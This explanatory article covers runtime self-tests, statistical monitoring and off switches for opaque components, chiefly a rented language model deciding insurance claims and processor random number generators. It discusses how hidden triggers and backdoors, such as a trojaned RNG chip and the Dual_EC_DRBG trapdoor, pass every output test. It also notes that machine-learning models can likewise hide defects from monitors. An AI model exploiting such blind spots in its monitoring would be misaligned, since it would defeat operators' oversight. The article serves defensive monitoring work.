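# Checking opaque AI components at runtime and switching them off

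## Opaque components, self-tests and disable mechanisms

An opaque component is a part of a system whose outputs the operator can observe but whose inner workings they cannot inspect or understand. Many AI systems depend on one, such as a language model that a company reaches over the internet or a perception network that a car maker buys from a supplier. Operators can protect themselves in two main ways. They can run self-tests, which check the component while it is in service, and they can keep a disable mechanism, which is any means of stopping the component or removing its ability to act (often called an "off switch" or "kill switch"). Both are older than AI, but engineers mostly built them for parts that somebody understood.

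### Secrecy and complexity

An insurer might rent a language model through a supplier's interface. For each claim, the insurer's software sends the model the claim form, the policy terms and an instruction, and the model returns either "approve" or "refer". The software pays approved claims automatically and sends referred claims to a human handler. The insurer can see what it sent and what came back, but not the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), the training data or the machines on which the model runs, and the supplier may change any of these without notice. This opacity comes from secrecy, so a different contract could in principle remove it.

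Even if the supplier handed over the weights, the component would remain opaque because of its complexity. The insurer would have billions of readable numbers but no explanation of why they lead to "refer" for one claim and "approve" for the next. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, attribute this difficulty to training, which adjusts the weights until the network does well on its examples. Nobody designs the resulting mechanism, so nobody can give the reasons why it should also work on the next input. The paper compares this with the older problem of putting off-the-shelf software, or software "of uncertain pedigree", into critical systems, and recommends a similar remedy, which is to assume little about the component and guard it from outside.

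The arrangement is common. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, and 17 of the teams used closed-source models. One team's agents work on behalf of clinicians, preparing the kind of approval requests that an insurer's claims office receives. The researchers recruited teams by starting from their own professional network and working outwards, so 17 in 20 illustrates the practice but is a poor estimate of any wider rate.

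### From a test to a shutdown

A test compares the component's current outputs with a reference, which is the recorded or specified behaviour that the operator expects. If the difference exceeds a limit, an alarm goes off. A person or a rule fixed in advance then determines the response. Often the response is a fallback, a simpler or better understood component or procedure that takes over. In the claims office, for example, handlers could read every claim themselves. A more serious alarm may call for shutdown into a safe state, in which the operator can leave the system without causing harm.

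Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a train that comes to a halt. The claims system has no equally safe way to fail, because stopping automatic payments prevents wrong payments but also delays money to people with flooded houses. The insurer can cut its own software's access to the model or block the payments, but the model keeps running at the supplier. An off switch that nobody has used since installation may also have stopped working, so engineers run proof tests, which are planned trials that show whether a disable mechanism would work when needed.

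A model still needs testing in service, even if the supplier evaluated it before release and the insurer tried it on old claims. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a system has run for *n* hours without failure, and the operator knows nothing else about it, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is about even. Similarly, ten thousand trial claims without a serious error support roughly even odds that the next ten thousand will also be free of one. Commercial aircraft must keep critical failures to about one in a billion hours, which testing alone could show only after some 115,000 years. The even-odds estimate also assumes that the trial inputs resemble the real ones and that the future resembles the past. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the second assumption no longer holds.

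Runtime testing checks more narrowly whether the component currently behaves acceptably on the inputs it actually receives. However, comparing its behavior with a recorded reference detects only changes. If the model already treated claimants from one district unfairly when the insurer recorded the reference, the reference includes that unfairness and the test will keep passing.

These tests work on outputs. An operator who holds the weights could also examine the model's internals, and Bloomfield and Rushby note some progress in linking learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, though they judge it well short of what assurance requires. An operator who rents the model has no access to its internals. The interface returns at most the text and its logprobs, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token, the unit of text it produces. Logprobs carry more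 information than "approve" alone, but they are still outputs and may look normal until a trigger occurs. A trigger is an input condition under which a component with a hidden defect misbehaves, such as the name of one particular repair garage on the form.

### Three kinds of self-test

In a known-answer test, the system sends the component a fixed input and compares the output with a stored correct one. The insurer could keep forty old claims whose correct decisions are undisputed and send them to the model every night. These claims are probes, sent only to test the model, and the insurer makes no payments based on the answers. Because the probes stay the same, any change in the answers must come from the component or from randomness in how it produces text. However, forty claims test only a tiny part of what the model does.

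A statistical test on a stream of outputs uses live traffic. The insurer measures how often the model refers claims, or how long its answers are, and compares the figures with the reference. The test does not need correct answers for comparison, which in service often come late or never. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes how practitioners therefore watch for drift, a shift in the distribution of inputs or outputs, as a stand-in for accuracy. Drift is an imperfect stand-in because it can occur even when the model is sound. After a storm, for example, a larger share of claims is difficult, so a sound model refers more of them.

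The operator can also have an independent component, such as a second model from another supplier or a set of written rules, decide the same claim, and count any disagreement against both. If two components each fail once in ten thousand cases and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a hundred million. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse components generally do better than single ones, but they see no feasible way to confirm that failures are independent and no strong reason to believe that they are. A hard input, such as a badly scanned invoice, may mislead both models in the same way, and the comparison then misses the error.

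Electronics engineers have used such checks, called built-in self-tests, for decades. Chips contain circuits that exercise their own logic and memory, and a personal computer checks its memory when it starts. Avionics test themselves at power-up, continuously in flight and at an operator's request, and the system switches to other equipment when there is a fault. In most cars with anti-lock brakes, the electronics test the system at set intervals. If they find a broken wire, the car reverts to ordinary braking, which is a good fallback. These tests are harder to apply to AI because less is known about how it can fail. A chip's designer can list the faults that might occur and work out what share of them a test detects, but nobody can draw up that list for a rented language model. Hardware random number generators are a closer comparison, since their outputs have no correct value to store.

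### False alarms and power

A statistical test always leaves room for luck, and the theory of hypothesis testing puts numbers on it. Suppose that over several months, while handlers checked every decision and were content, the model referred 10 per cent of claims. The insurer now counts the referrals among the next 50. The null hypothesis is that all is well, which here means that each claim still has a 10 per cent chance of referral, independently of the others. The probability of exactly *k* referrals is then

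C(50, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(50 − *k*),

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims out of 50. The average is 5. Say the insurer sounds the alarm at 10 or more. Adding up the formula from 10 to 50 gives 0.025, so a sound model sets off the alarm in 2.5 per cent of batches. This is the false alarm rate, the probability that a test fails although the component is sound.

If the count is 11, the p-value is 0.9 per cent. This is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis holds. The calculation assumes that the model is sound, so the p-value is not the probability that the model is sound, though people often misread it that way.

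Power is the probability that a test fails when a given fault is present, and it depends on the fault:

| Claims in the batch | Alarm at | False alarm rate | Power if the rate is now 20% | Power if the rate is now 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 or more | 5.8% | 69% | 14% |
| 50 | 10 or more | 2.5% | 56% | 7% |
| 100 | 17 or more | 2.1% | 81% | 9% |

With 50 claims, a lower limit makes the test more likely to detect a real increase in the referral rate, but it also causes more false alarms. Using more claims makes a doubled rate much easier to detect but barely helps to detect a gradual rise from 10 to 12 per cent.

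The test in the table also misses the more expensive fault, in which the model stops referring claims and pays out money that it should not, because the referral count then falls. The insurer can add an alarm for batches with no referrals, which make up 0.5 per cent of a sound model's batches. But if the referral rate halves to 5 per cent, only 8 per cent of batches will have no referrals, so at this sample size a halving is far harder to catch than a doubling.

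Repeated testing also causes false alarms. An insurer that tests one batch of 50 a day, with the alarm set at 10, will get about nine false alarms a year even if nothing is wrong with the model. One solution is an e-process, a running measure of evidence against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong, which stays valid however often anyone checks it. Some outputs can't be reduced to a count and compared with an agreed rate. To compare last month's written explanations with this month's, for example, the insurer needs a two-sample test, which assesses whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution.

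### How practitioners monitor models now

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) is a 25-question survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries. The researchers recruited 63 through LinkedIn and X and paid the other 28 through Prolific, a survey platform. Nearly four fifths of the respondents lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could verify where they worked. The percentages are best read as self-reports from a mixed group of engineers.

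Of these respondents, 77 per cent monitor their models in production and 70 per cent had encountered runtime issues, most often a decline in output quality. The paper gives 58 per cent as the share of those who monitor who had encountered issues, but this must be a share of all respondents, because adding the 19 per cent who monitor and had encountered none gives 77. About three quarters of those who monitor had therefore encountered issues, compared with under half of those who do not. A single survey cannot show whether monitoring reveals faults or faults lead people to monitor.

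Automated techniques were the most common, used by 47 per cent of respondents, while 19 per cent relied on manual checks and 9 per cent on complaints and other feedback from users. About two in five respondents took three days or more to find and fix an issue. In three days, a faulty model handling a thousand claims a day would decide three thousand claims unless a fallback took over at the alarm. Only a third of the sample answered the question about difficulties. They complained that thresholds are hard to set and that false alarms wear people out, which fits the arithmetic above. Just one respondent named tracking model versions and updates as a priority, though the questionnaire did not list it among the choices. It ought to rank high for anyone who rents a model. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep old versions running beside new ones because an upgrade can break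 a working system, and 74 per cent of the deployed systems in their wider survey depend mainly on people to evaluate the outputs.

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) take a broader view in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and Google, screened 6,860 distinct items and, after following up references, kept 37 academic works and 57 other sources, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. In these sources, software now does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do much of the work of setting up the monitors and finding out what an alarm means. Statistical tests against a reference appear mainly with older predictive models. For language models, the sources tend to describe using a second language model as a judge. This is a form of comparison with another component, so the same doubt about independence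 applies.

The evidence that any of this works is thin. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and nine report one in live production. This is partly because the reviewers left out methods that no practitioner had built or used, so they excluded tests with excellent laboratory results but no deployment, while a vendor's page claiming many customers could be included. The counts should be treated as approximate, because after a pilot on ten sources, two reviewers split the rest and each extracted the data from half. Even so, an insurer that buys a monitoring tool for its claims model will seldom find a published figure for how reliably the tool detects the faults the insurer cares about, and will have to measure that itself.

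## Random number generators, a small complete case

The random number generator inside a processor is a far simpler opaque component than a language model, and engineers have worked out a complete scheme for testing it, raising an alarm and switching it off. It only has to produce numbers that nobody can predict. Computers need these numbers mainly for secret keys, such as the one that protects a claimant's connection to an insurer's website, because anyone who can guess the numbers can guess the key.

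### Why users cannot inspect the generator

Programs on Intel and AMD processors request random numbers with two instructions, RDRAND and RDSEED. In Intel's design, a circuit turns thermal noise in the silicon into bits. A conditioner uses a cipher to compress two 256-bit blocks of noise into one. RDSEED returns these conditioned bits. RDRAND uses them as the starting point of a fixed calculation, which produces up to 511 outputs of 128 bits each before it takes a new starting point. Both instructions set the carry flag, a bit that is 1 if the number is valid and 0 if the request failed.

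The conditioner makes even weak noise look random, so a user could read millions of the generator's numbers without learning whether the noise was good. The useful tests must therefore run inside the chip, on the raw noise. The user learns their results only through the carry flag, which the generator itself sets.

The standard reference for such tests is *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (SP 800-90B, 2018), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST requires developers to test the noise before it is conditioned. It advises against the usual randomness tests, which look for unbiased, independent bits, because natural noise rarely has both properties and a sound source would almost always fail. NIST's own tests check whether the noise is still about as unpredictable as the manufacturer claimed.

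The claim is a value for H, the min-entropy per sample. If the most likely value of a sample has probability *p*, then H = −log2(*p*) bits. A fair coin has an H of 1, and a source whose most likely value occurs a quarter of the time has an H of 2. The tests also use α, the false alarm rate, which NIST sets to 2^−20, about one in a million, in its calculations.

### The repetition count test

This test looks for a source that has stuck on one value:

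1. Store the first sample and set a counter to 1.
2. Take the next sample. If it equals the stored one, add 1 to the counter, and signal a failure if the counter has reached the cutoff *C*.
3. If it differs, store the new sample instead and set the counter back to 1.
4. Go back to step 2.

The first sample of a run can be anything. Each later one matches it with a probability of at most 2^−H, so the chance that *C* samples in a row are identical is at most 2^(−H(*C* − 1)). The smallest *C* that keeps this at or below α is

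*C* = 1 + ⌈−log2(α) / H⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With H = 1 and α = 2^−20, *C* is 1 + 20 = 21. A stuck source fails after 21 samples.

Even at a probability of one in a million, a fast source can raise false alarms often. Fair bits produce a run of 21 about once every 2.1 million bits, so a source that delivers a million bits a second would raise a false alarm roughly every two seconds. NIST recommends an α between 2^−20 and 2^−40 and accepts lower values. At 2^−40 the cutoff is 41, and the same source would raise a false alarm about every 25 days.

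False alarms can also carry information. *On-line Anomaly Detection and Qualification of Random Bit Streams* (2024) describes running the test on bit streams with α at 2^−20 and measuring the gaps between failures, which matched those expected from an unbiased source. A less random source fails more often, so the average gap also gives a rough estimate of H, but some estimates fell outside the physically possible range.

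NIST acknowledges that the repetition count test detects little. Suppose a source has a claimed entropy H of 8 bits per sample and a cutoff of 6, and a fault halves its entropy, so that each sample matches the previous one with probability 1/16. The test raises an alarm only after five matches in a row, which takes about 16^5 samples, or a million.

### The adaptive proportion test

The second test checks whether a value has become too common, even if it doesn't occur several times in a row. It takes one sample and counts how often the same value occurs in a window that starts with that sample. If the count reaches the cutoff, the test fails. Otherwise, when the window ends, a new one starts with the next sample. The window is 1,024 samples long if the source produces only ones and zeros, and 512 if it produces more than two values. The cutoff is the smallest count that a sound source would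 reach with a probability of at most α, calculated with the same binomial formula as the insurer's count of referred claims. For a source of ones and zeros with H = 1, the cutoff is 589 and the average count is 512.

Suppose a fault makes the source give ones 51 per cent of the time. If the window starts with a one, at least 588 of the other 1,023 samples must also be ones. They average 522 with a standard deviation of 16, so 588 is about four standard deviations too high, and the binomial formula gives a probability of 1.9 in 100,000. If the window starts with a zero, the test counts zeros, which have become rarer, and it almost never fails. A window therefore fails with probability 0.51 × 0.000019, or about 1 in 100,000. The same calculation for larger biases gives:

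| Share of ones | Entropy per bit | Chance that a window fails | Average number of bits before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 51% | 0.97 | 1 in 100,000 | 110 million |
| 55% | 0.86 | 3% | 32,000 |
| 60% | 0.74 | 57% | 1,800 |
| 71% | 0.50 | 71% | 1,400 |

The source with 51 per cent ones fails ten times as often as a sound one, but on average it delivers about 13 megabytes before the first alarm. The repetition count test hardly helps, because runs of 21 identical bits become only about 8 per cent more common. A plain count over a million bits would reveal the bias, because it would show about 10,000 extra ones, while chance alone usually moves the count by about 500. The windowed test misses the bias because each window is short and the test carries nothing over from one window to the next.

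NIST designed the two tests to detect gross failures using few resources. Developers who substitute their own tests must still detect such failures. With H = 1, a substitute must have at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting, within 50,000 samples, a rise in one value's share to 71 per cent. A bias of one percentage point is minor by comparison, since the source keeps 97 per cent of its entropy. NIST also lets developers check for an excess of the other value in the same window. This catches a strong bias whichever value comes first, but it nearly doubles the false alarm rate.

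The tests' power also depends on how much entropy is claimed. A cautious claim makes the key safer but lets the source decay further before the tests raise an alarm. *Zirah* (2026), which describes a device that signs messages with keys made from electrical noise, uses 8-bit samples but claims only one bit of entropy for each. The cutoffs are then 21 repetitions and 311 occurrences in a window of 512. If the samples really carry more than one bit, one value could grow to half of all samples and still average only 256 occurrences per window, well below the cutoff. Hill, in *The SP800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs*, warns that cutoffs computed from the assessed entropy will probably cause far fewer false alarms than intended and may reduce power against some faults.

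### What happens when a test fails

NIST requires at least 1,024 samples to pass both tests, or approved substitutes, at start-up. The tests then continue while the source runs, and the program that uses the numbers must be able to request a fresh check at any time. When a test fails, the source must notify that program. A developer may treat some failures as temporary disturbances, but only with evidence that they are temporary and that the tests will still detect a permanent fault. After a permanent fault, the source must not produce any output, but NIST allows a reset, for example on a remote system that has to keep working and whose hardware nobody can replace quickly.

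The tests don't hold back samples while they count, so bad numbers may already be part of a key when a test raises an alarm. *Zirah* reduces this risk by testing each time before the device makes a key or signs anything. The device first pulls its noise input to ground for five milliseconds and releases it, so that a disconnected input shows up as a voltage near zero. It then takes 1,024 samples, which must pass both tests and vary by a minimum amount. If any check fails, the device refuses to make keys or sign until a later start-up test succeeds. Refusing is a good safe state for a signing device if its owner can wait.

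### When the generator reported success and was wrong

All of this relies on the carry flag, and on some AMD processors the flag was wrong. Lendacky's 2019 patch, *x86/CPU/AMD*, reported trouble with RDRAND on two older AMD processor families after the computer woke from sleep. The BIOS, the firmware that prepares the machine for use, caused it by skipping steps needed to restore the generator. The patch did not specify what RDRAND returned. Lutomirski (2019) replied by asking AMD to document exactly what went wrong, because AMD's manual guarantees a valid number whenever the flag is 1. According to a comment in Linux's code, RDRAND has usually failed by outputting the same value over and over "as a result of past CPU bugs".

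Lendacky's fix, which Linux adopted within days, hides the RDRAND instruction by removing it from the list of processor features that programs normally check. The instruction still runs, so a program that infers the feature from the processor's model number can keep using it. An owner who knows that RDRAND works on a machine can make it visible again with a start-up option. Another developer objected that users shouldn't have to decide this.

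Linux used to print a warning when RDRAND looked wrong and suggest that the user disable it. Donenfeld's patch *random* (2022) removed that option and made the kernel, the core of the operating system, disable both instructions automatically if RDRAND fails an improved test. The test is now in Yu and Anvin's *arch/x86/kernel/cpu/rdrand.c* (2011). At start-up the kernel takes eight numbers from RDRAND, and at least five of the last seven must differ from the number before. This always catches a stuck generator and almost never rejects a working one.

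However, an intermittent fault can pass such a test. In October 2025, Price reported in the patch *x86/amd* that on AMD's Zen 5 processors, more than 10 per cent of the RDSEED results marked as successful could be zero. He reproduced the fault by having some threads call RDSEED constantly while others filled about 90 per cent of the memory. A brief test on an idle machine could easily miss it, and Linux's test doesn't call RDSEED at all. Even if it did, and one result in ten were zero at random, its check of eight results would pass more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

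The repetition count test would have done much better. A sound 32-bit number has an H of 32, so the cutoff is 1 + ⌈20/32⌉ = 2, and two equal numbers in a row set off the alarm. If one number in ten is zero, the alarm goes off after about 110 numbers on average. Users can therefore catch some gross faults from the outside if they test continuously and under real load.

AMD confirmed in a security bulletin that the fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED but not the 64-bit form. It offered three workarounds: use the 64-bit form, hide the instruction, or treat every zero as a failure and try again. Corrections to the processors' internal code followed from late October to the end of December. H. Peter Anvin, a Linux developer, had meanwhile argued that RDSEED "must not" fail silently and that Linux should disable it broadly until AMD knew the true extent of the problem. Price extended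 his patch to all Zen 5 processors, and the version that Linux adopted on 28 October checks whether a processor has the corrected code.

Switching off RDSEED caused new problems. Linux has a single feature flag for all three forms, so hiding the faulty ones also hid the sound one, as a FreeBSD code review noted. In the discussion of Price's second version, a user reported that programs built with Qt, a widely used software library, no longer started on some systems. Their makers had compiled Qt assuming that RDSEED was present, and although the disable mechanism worked, Qt stopped when the feature was missing. Linux offers other sources of random numbers, but nobody had tested the fallback to them.

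Linux itself was in little danger. In the thread on Price's first report, Donenfeld considered the worst case, in which the kernel had no source of randomness but RDSEED. It would draw 768 bits before producing its first output, and with a tenth of them bad it would still have 688 good ones, more than the 256 it needs. He was less sure about RDRAND. If part of the starting value for RDRAND's calculation were stuck at zero, the output would still look random, and he saw no way to detect this from outside. An AMD engineer replied that, as far as he knew, RDRAND was unaffected.

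### Predictable numbers that pass every test

Donenfeld's worry points to a limit that better tests cannot remove, which is that tests on outputs cannot detect whether somebody else can predict them. A generator could ignore the noise and encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret 128-bit key. Whoever holds the key could then calculate every output in advance. If the cipher is sound, the outputs would still pass the repetition count test, the adaptive proportion test and every other test that anyone could feasibly run. A feasible test that could tell them from true randomness would be an attack on the cipher, and a sound cipher has no feasible attack of that kind.

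Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 how a manufacturer could build such a weakness into hardware. Working from Intel's published design, they changed the doping of a few transistors (the impurities that determine how the silicon conducts). This fixed most of the generator's internal state, leaving so few unknown bits that an attacker could try every combination. The output still passed standard statistical tests. They could also choose the fixed bits so that the chip passed its built-in self-test, which compared a short checksum with a known answer. Because the wiring stayed the same, ordinary inspection under a microscope would not reveal the change. The paper gives no evidence that anyone has sold such a chip.

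Dual_EC_DRBG raised the same problem in a published algorithm, which NIST standardized in 2006. The generator multiplies two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, by a secret number. The product with Q supplies the output, and the product with P supplies the next secret number. Anyone who knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q can multiply the output by *d* to get the next secret, and from it all later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each result, but that leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possible trapdoor in 2007. The US National Security Agency had supplied the points without showing how it chose them, and press reports in 2013, based on leaked documents, suggested that the agency had planted the weakness. NIST then advised against the algorithm and later withdrew it. Nobody has shown publicly that anyone holds *d*. Cryptographers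 had also found a slight bias in the output, but it was unrelated to the trapdoor and would not have led a tester to it.

### Mixing several sources

The usual answer is to combine several independent sources, so that users don't have to trust any one of them. The simplest way is XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If one bit is fair and independent of the other, the result is also fair, because the fair bit reverses the other bit half the time. This holds even if the other bit is biased, stuck or known to an enemy. XOR also helps when every source is slightly biased. Two independent sources that each give ones 51 per cent of the time give ones 49.98 per cent of the time when combined.

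The weak point is the assumption that the sources are independent. A malicious generator that can read the other source's bits before producing its own can choose bits that cancel them. Taylor Hornby demonstrated such an attack against older versions of Linux with a simulated backdoor in RDRAND, and developers changed the code in 2013. Linux now combines the processor's numbers with other data, such as the timing of hardware events, using a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its inputs irreversibly. A malicious source that could read all the other inputs could still try several values and keep the one with the most convenient hash, but it would control only a few bits this way.

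Users who distrust the processor can set the option *random.trust_cpu* to off. Linux then still mixes in the processor's numbers but no longer counts them towards the randomness it needs before its own generator is ready. This may cause a delay on a machine that has few other sources of randomness when it starts. The setting is milder than disabling the instruction, and it protects against an untrustworthy generator that passes every test.

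Researchers have shown that machine-learning models, like random number generators, can contain defects that no feasible test on their outputs reveals. Mixing several sources protects against a bad generator, because the mixed number is good if any one source is good. An insurer cannot protect itself from a rented model this way. If it combines a correct decision on a claim with a wrong one, the two disagree, and somebody still has to find out which is right.

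## Designing a self-test for a model

Anyone who builds a self-test for a model has to decide what counts as a correct output, which inputs to test, what to compare the outputs with and which statistic to calculate. NIST made most of these choices for random number generators. Nobody has made them for the insurer's claims model, and the hardest choice is what counts as correct.

### Testing without an answer key

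When the model returns "approve", the insurer's software can't check the answer against the right decision, because if it had that decision it would not need the model. Handlers read every referred claim, so the insurer soon learns which referrals were unnecessary. But it rarely learns which approvals were wrong, because nobody reads the approved claims and overpaid claimants seldom complain. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, lists such delayed or partial feedback among the common difficulties of monitoring.

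The insurer can get some of the missing answers by having handlers decide a random sample of approved claims again. This gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but slowly. If 2 per cent of approvals are wrong and handlers recheck ten a day, they find one error every five days on average.

For the rest, the insurer needs a surrogate, a measurable property that usually changes when the answers get worse. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) propose a general design that monitors surrogates on live inputs, because neural networks often fail on inputs that nobody thought to test. For example, systems that look for polyps in medical images find fewer when the images come from another hospital or the lighting changes. They also recommend that engineers test the monitor by feeding it artificially altered inputs and checking that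 it raises an alarm. They report no measurements of how well the whole design works, and a surrogate can stay within its normal range while the answers are wrong.

### Choosing the inputs and the reference

Testing on live traffic takes almost no extra work, but a storm can cause a false alarm by changing the mix of claims. Suppose the model refers 25 per cent of storm claims and 8.3 per cent of all others. If storms cause a tenth of the claims, it refers 10 per cent overall. In a week when storms cause four tenths of the claims, it refers 15 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. An insurer can avoid this by testing storm claims and other claims separately.

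Probes avoid it too, but they cost money and cover only what the insurer thought to include. One compromise is to save a random sample of last month's real claims and resend them later, so that the probes resemble real traffic.

The choice of reference depends on whether the supplier has published the model's weights. If it has, the insurer can run the model on a machine it controls and record the outputs. Otherwise, the insurer can only record the outputs of the supplier's service, ideally while handlers are checking every decision.

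Some monitors compare each week with the week before, so the operator does not have to record a new reference after every accepted change. But a moving reference hides slow changes. If the referral rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point each week, no weekly comparison would show much difference, but the rate would drop from 10 to about 5 per cent in a year.

### Testing a classifier's predictions and confidences

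Suppose the insurer also buys a classifier that sorts photographs of damaged cars into "minor" and "severe" and gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. The simplest statistic is the share of photographs labelled "severe", which the insurer can test with the same binomial formula as the referrals. Confidences are often more informative, because a classifier's confidence can fall before its answers change.

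A common way to compare two sets of confidences is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value *c* between 0 and 1, it takes the share of confidences at or below *c* in the reference and in the current set. The statistic *D* is the largest gap between the two shares. If nothing has changed and each set contains *n* photographs, *D* exceeds

1.36 × √(2/*n*)

about 5 per cent of the time. With 500 photographs in each set, this limit is 0.086. If 20 per cent of the confidences used to be at or below 0.8 and 30 per cent are now, *D* is at least 0.10 and the alarm goes off.

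With 100,000 photographs in each set, the limit falls to 0.006, so a shift of one percentage point also sets off the alarm, even if it has no practical importance. Leest and colleagues name excessive alerts from two-sample tests as one cause of the alarm fatigue practitioners complain about. The insurer can reduce these alerts by also choosing the smallest gap that matters, say 0.05, and ignoring anything smaller.

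Even a large shift may be harmless. Leest and colleagues imagine an online shop that uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and then sees a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. The cause could be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, in which case the shop could wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how young people shop, the model needs retraining. If a change in data format has corrupted the inputs, the pipeline needs repair. The statistical alarm is the same in each case, so engineers need other records, such as campaign dates and error logs, to identify the cause.

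Some methods use the confidences to estimate accuracy. If a classifier is calibrated, meaning that its answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and likewise for other values, then its average confidence over a batch equals its expected accuracy. A fall in the average from 0.94 to 0.88 over 1,000 photographs would suggest about 60 more wrong answers. The estimate fails under concept drift, in which the right answer for the same input changes. If repair prices rise, for example, damage that used to count as minor may become expensive enough to be severe. Accuracy would then fall without any change in the photographs, predictions or confidences.

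An overall average can also hide a fault in a small group. Suppose the claims come equally from 20 districts and the referral rate in one of them triples from 10 to 30 per cent. In a batch of 1,000 claims, this adds ten referrals to the usual hundred, and chance alone often moves the total by that much. An alarm set at 10 or more referrals among that district's 50 claims would detect the change 96 per cent of the time. But testing all 20 districts this way gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm per batch, so the insurer has to raise the alarm threshold and accept a lower chance of detecting a real fault.

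### Checking relations between outputs

A metamorphic test checks a relation that must hold between two or more outputs, so it needs neither an answer key nor a recorded reference. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed the idea in 1998 for programs whose correct results are hard to obtain. For example, a program that calculates sines must return the same value for 1.234 and π − 1.234, apart from rounding, and a tester can check this without knowing the sine of 1.234.

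The insurer can reorder the invoices on a claim, or write the dates in another format, and require the same decision. It can double the amount claimed and require the model to be at least as likely to refer the claim. It can also test for unfairness by changing only the claimant's address.

Suppose it takes 400 old claims and sends each one twice, once with an address in district A and once with an address in district B. The two decisions agree in 376 pairs and differ in 24. In 18 of those 24, the model refers only the version from district B. If the district makes no difference, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 is then 2.3 per cent, which is fairly strong evidence against the model. Randomness in the model's answers does not invalidate the test, because it is equally likely to produce disagreements in either direction.

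Unlike a comparison with the reference, this test can reveal unfairness already present in the reference. But it works only if the chosen relation must hold. If district B floods more often, for example, it might be right to treat some claims from there differently. Satisfying every relation also doesn't make a model useful, since a model that approved every claim would pass all the tests above.

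### Why exact known-answer tests fail on language models

A known-answer test on a chip can require an exact match, but a language model often gives different answers to the same question. Most of this variation is deliberate. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it draws one at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives "approve" 70 per cent and "refer" 30 per cent, at *T* = 1 the answer is "refer" about three times in ten. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities become 84 and 16 per cent. At *T* = 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the answer should be "approve" every time.

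In practice, even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces this to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a program that starts with 10^20, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first.

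A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The batch size affects the order in which the server's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, add up numbers, so the result for one claim depends slightly on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation is not caused by parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as people often assume. When it repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

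These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too. A one-word claims decision is therefore much easier to reproduce than a long explanation, unless the top two answers are so close in probability that rounding can change which one the model gives.

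The lab's remedy is batch-invariant inference, which uses kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical, but inference is slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without the kernels and 42 seconds with them, down from 55 before the lab improved one of the kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the kernels into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

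An operator that runs its own model this way, at temperature 0, can use exact known-answer tests again. As long as the hardware and software stay the same, a single different token means something else has changed. But the kernels do not guarantee the same result on different hardware or software versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs at temperature 0 varied across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones greatly reduced the variation.

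Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, go further by fixing the order of additions across processor types. With this change, the linear layers, which do most of the model's arithmetic, gave bit-identical results on three generations of Nvidia processors in every case tested. They also found that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the instructions, so a comparison that ran past midnight accidentally used different prompts. This alone produced apparent differences between processors in up to 37.6 per cent of cases. An insurer that writes the date into its instructions should use the same date in every probe.

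A customer who rents a model usually cannot control the kernels or the hardware, so it has to count wrong answers instead of requiring an exact match. Suppose the insurer sends its forty old claims every night and a sound model gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If the alarm goes off at four or more wrong answers, there will be a false alarm on 0.8 per cent of nights. If accuracy on these claims falls to 90 per cent, the alarm will go off on 58 per cent of nights. Detecting smaller changes requires a more sensitive statistic.

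### Comparing samples of text

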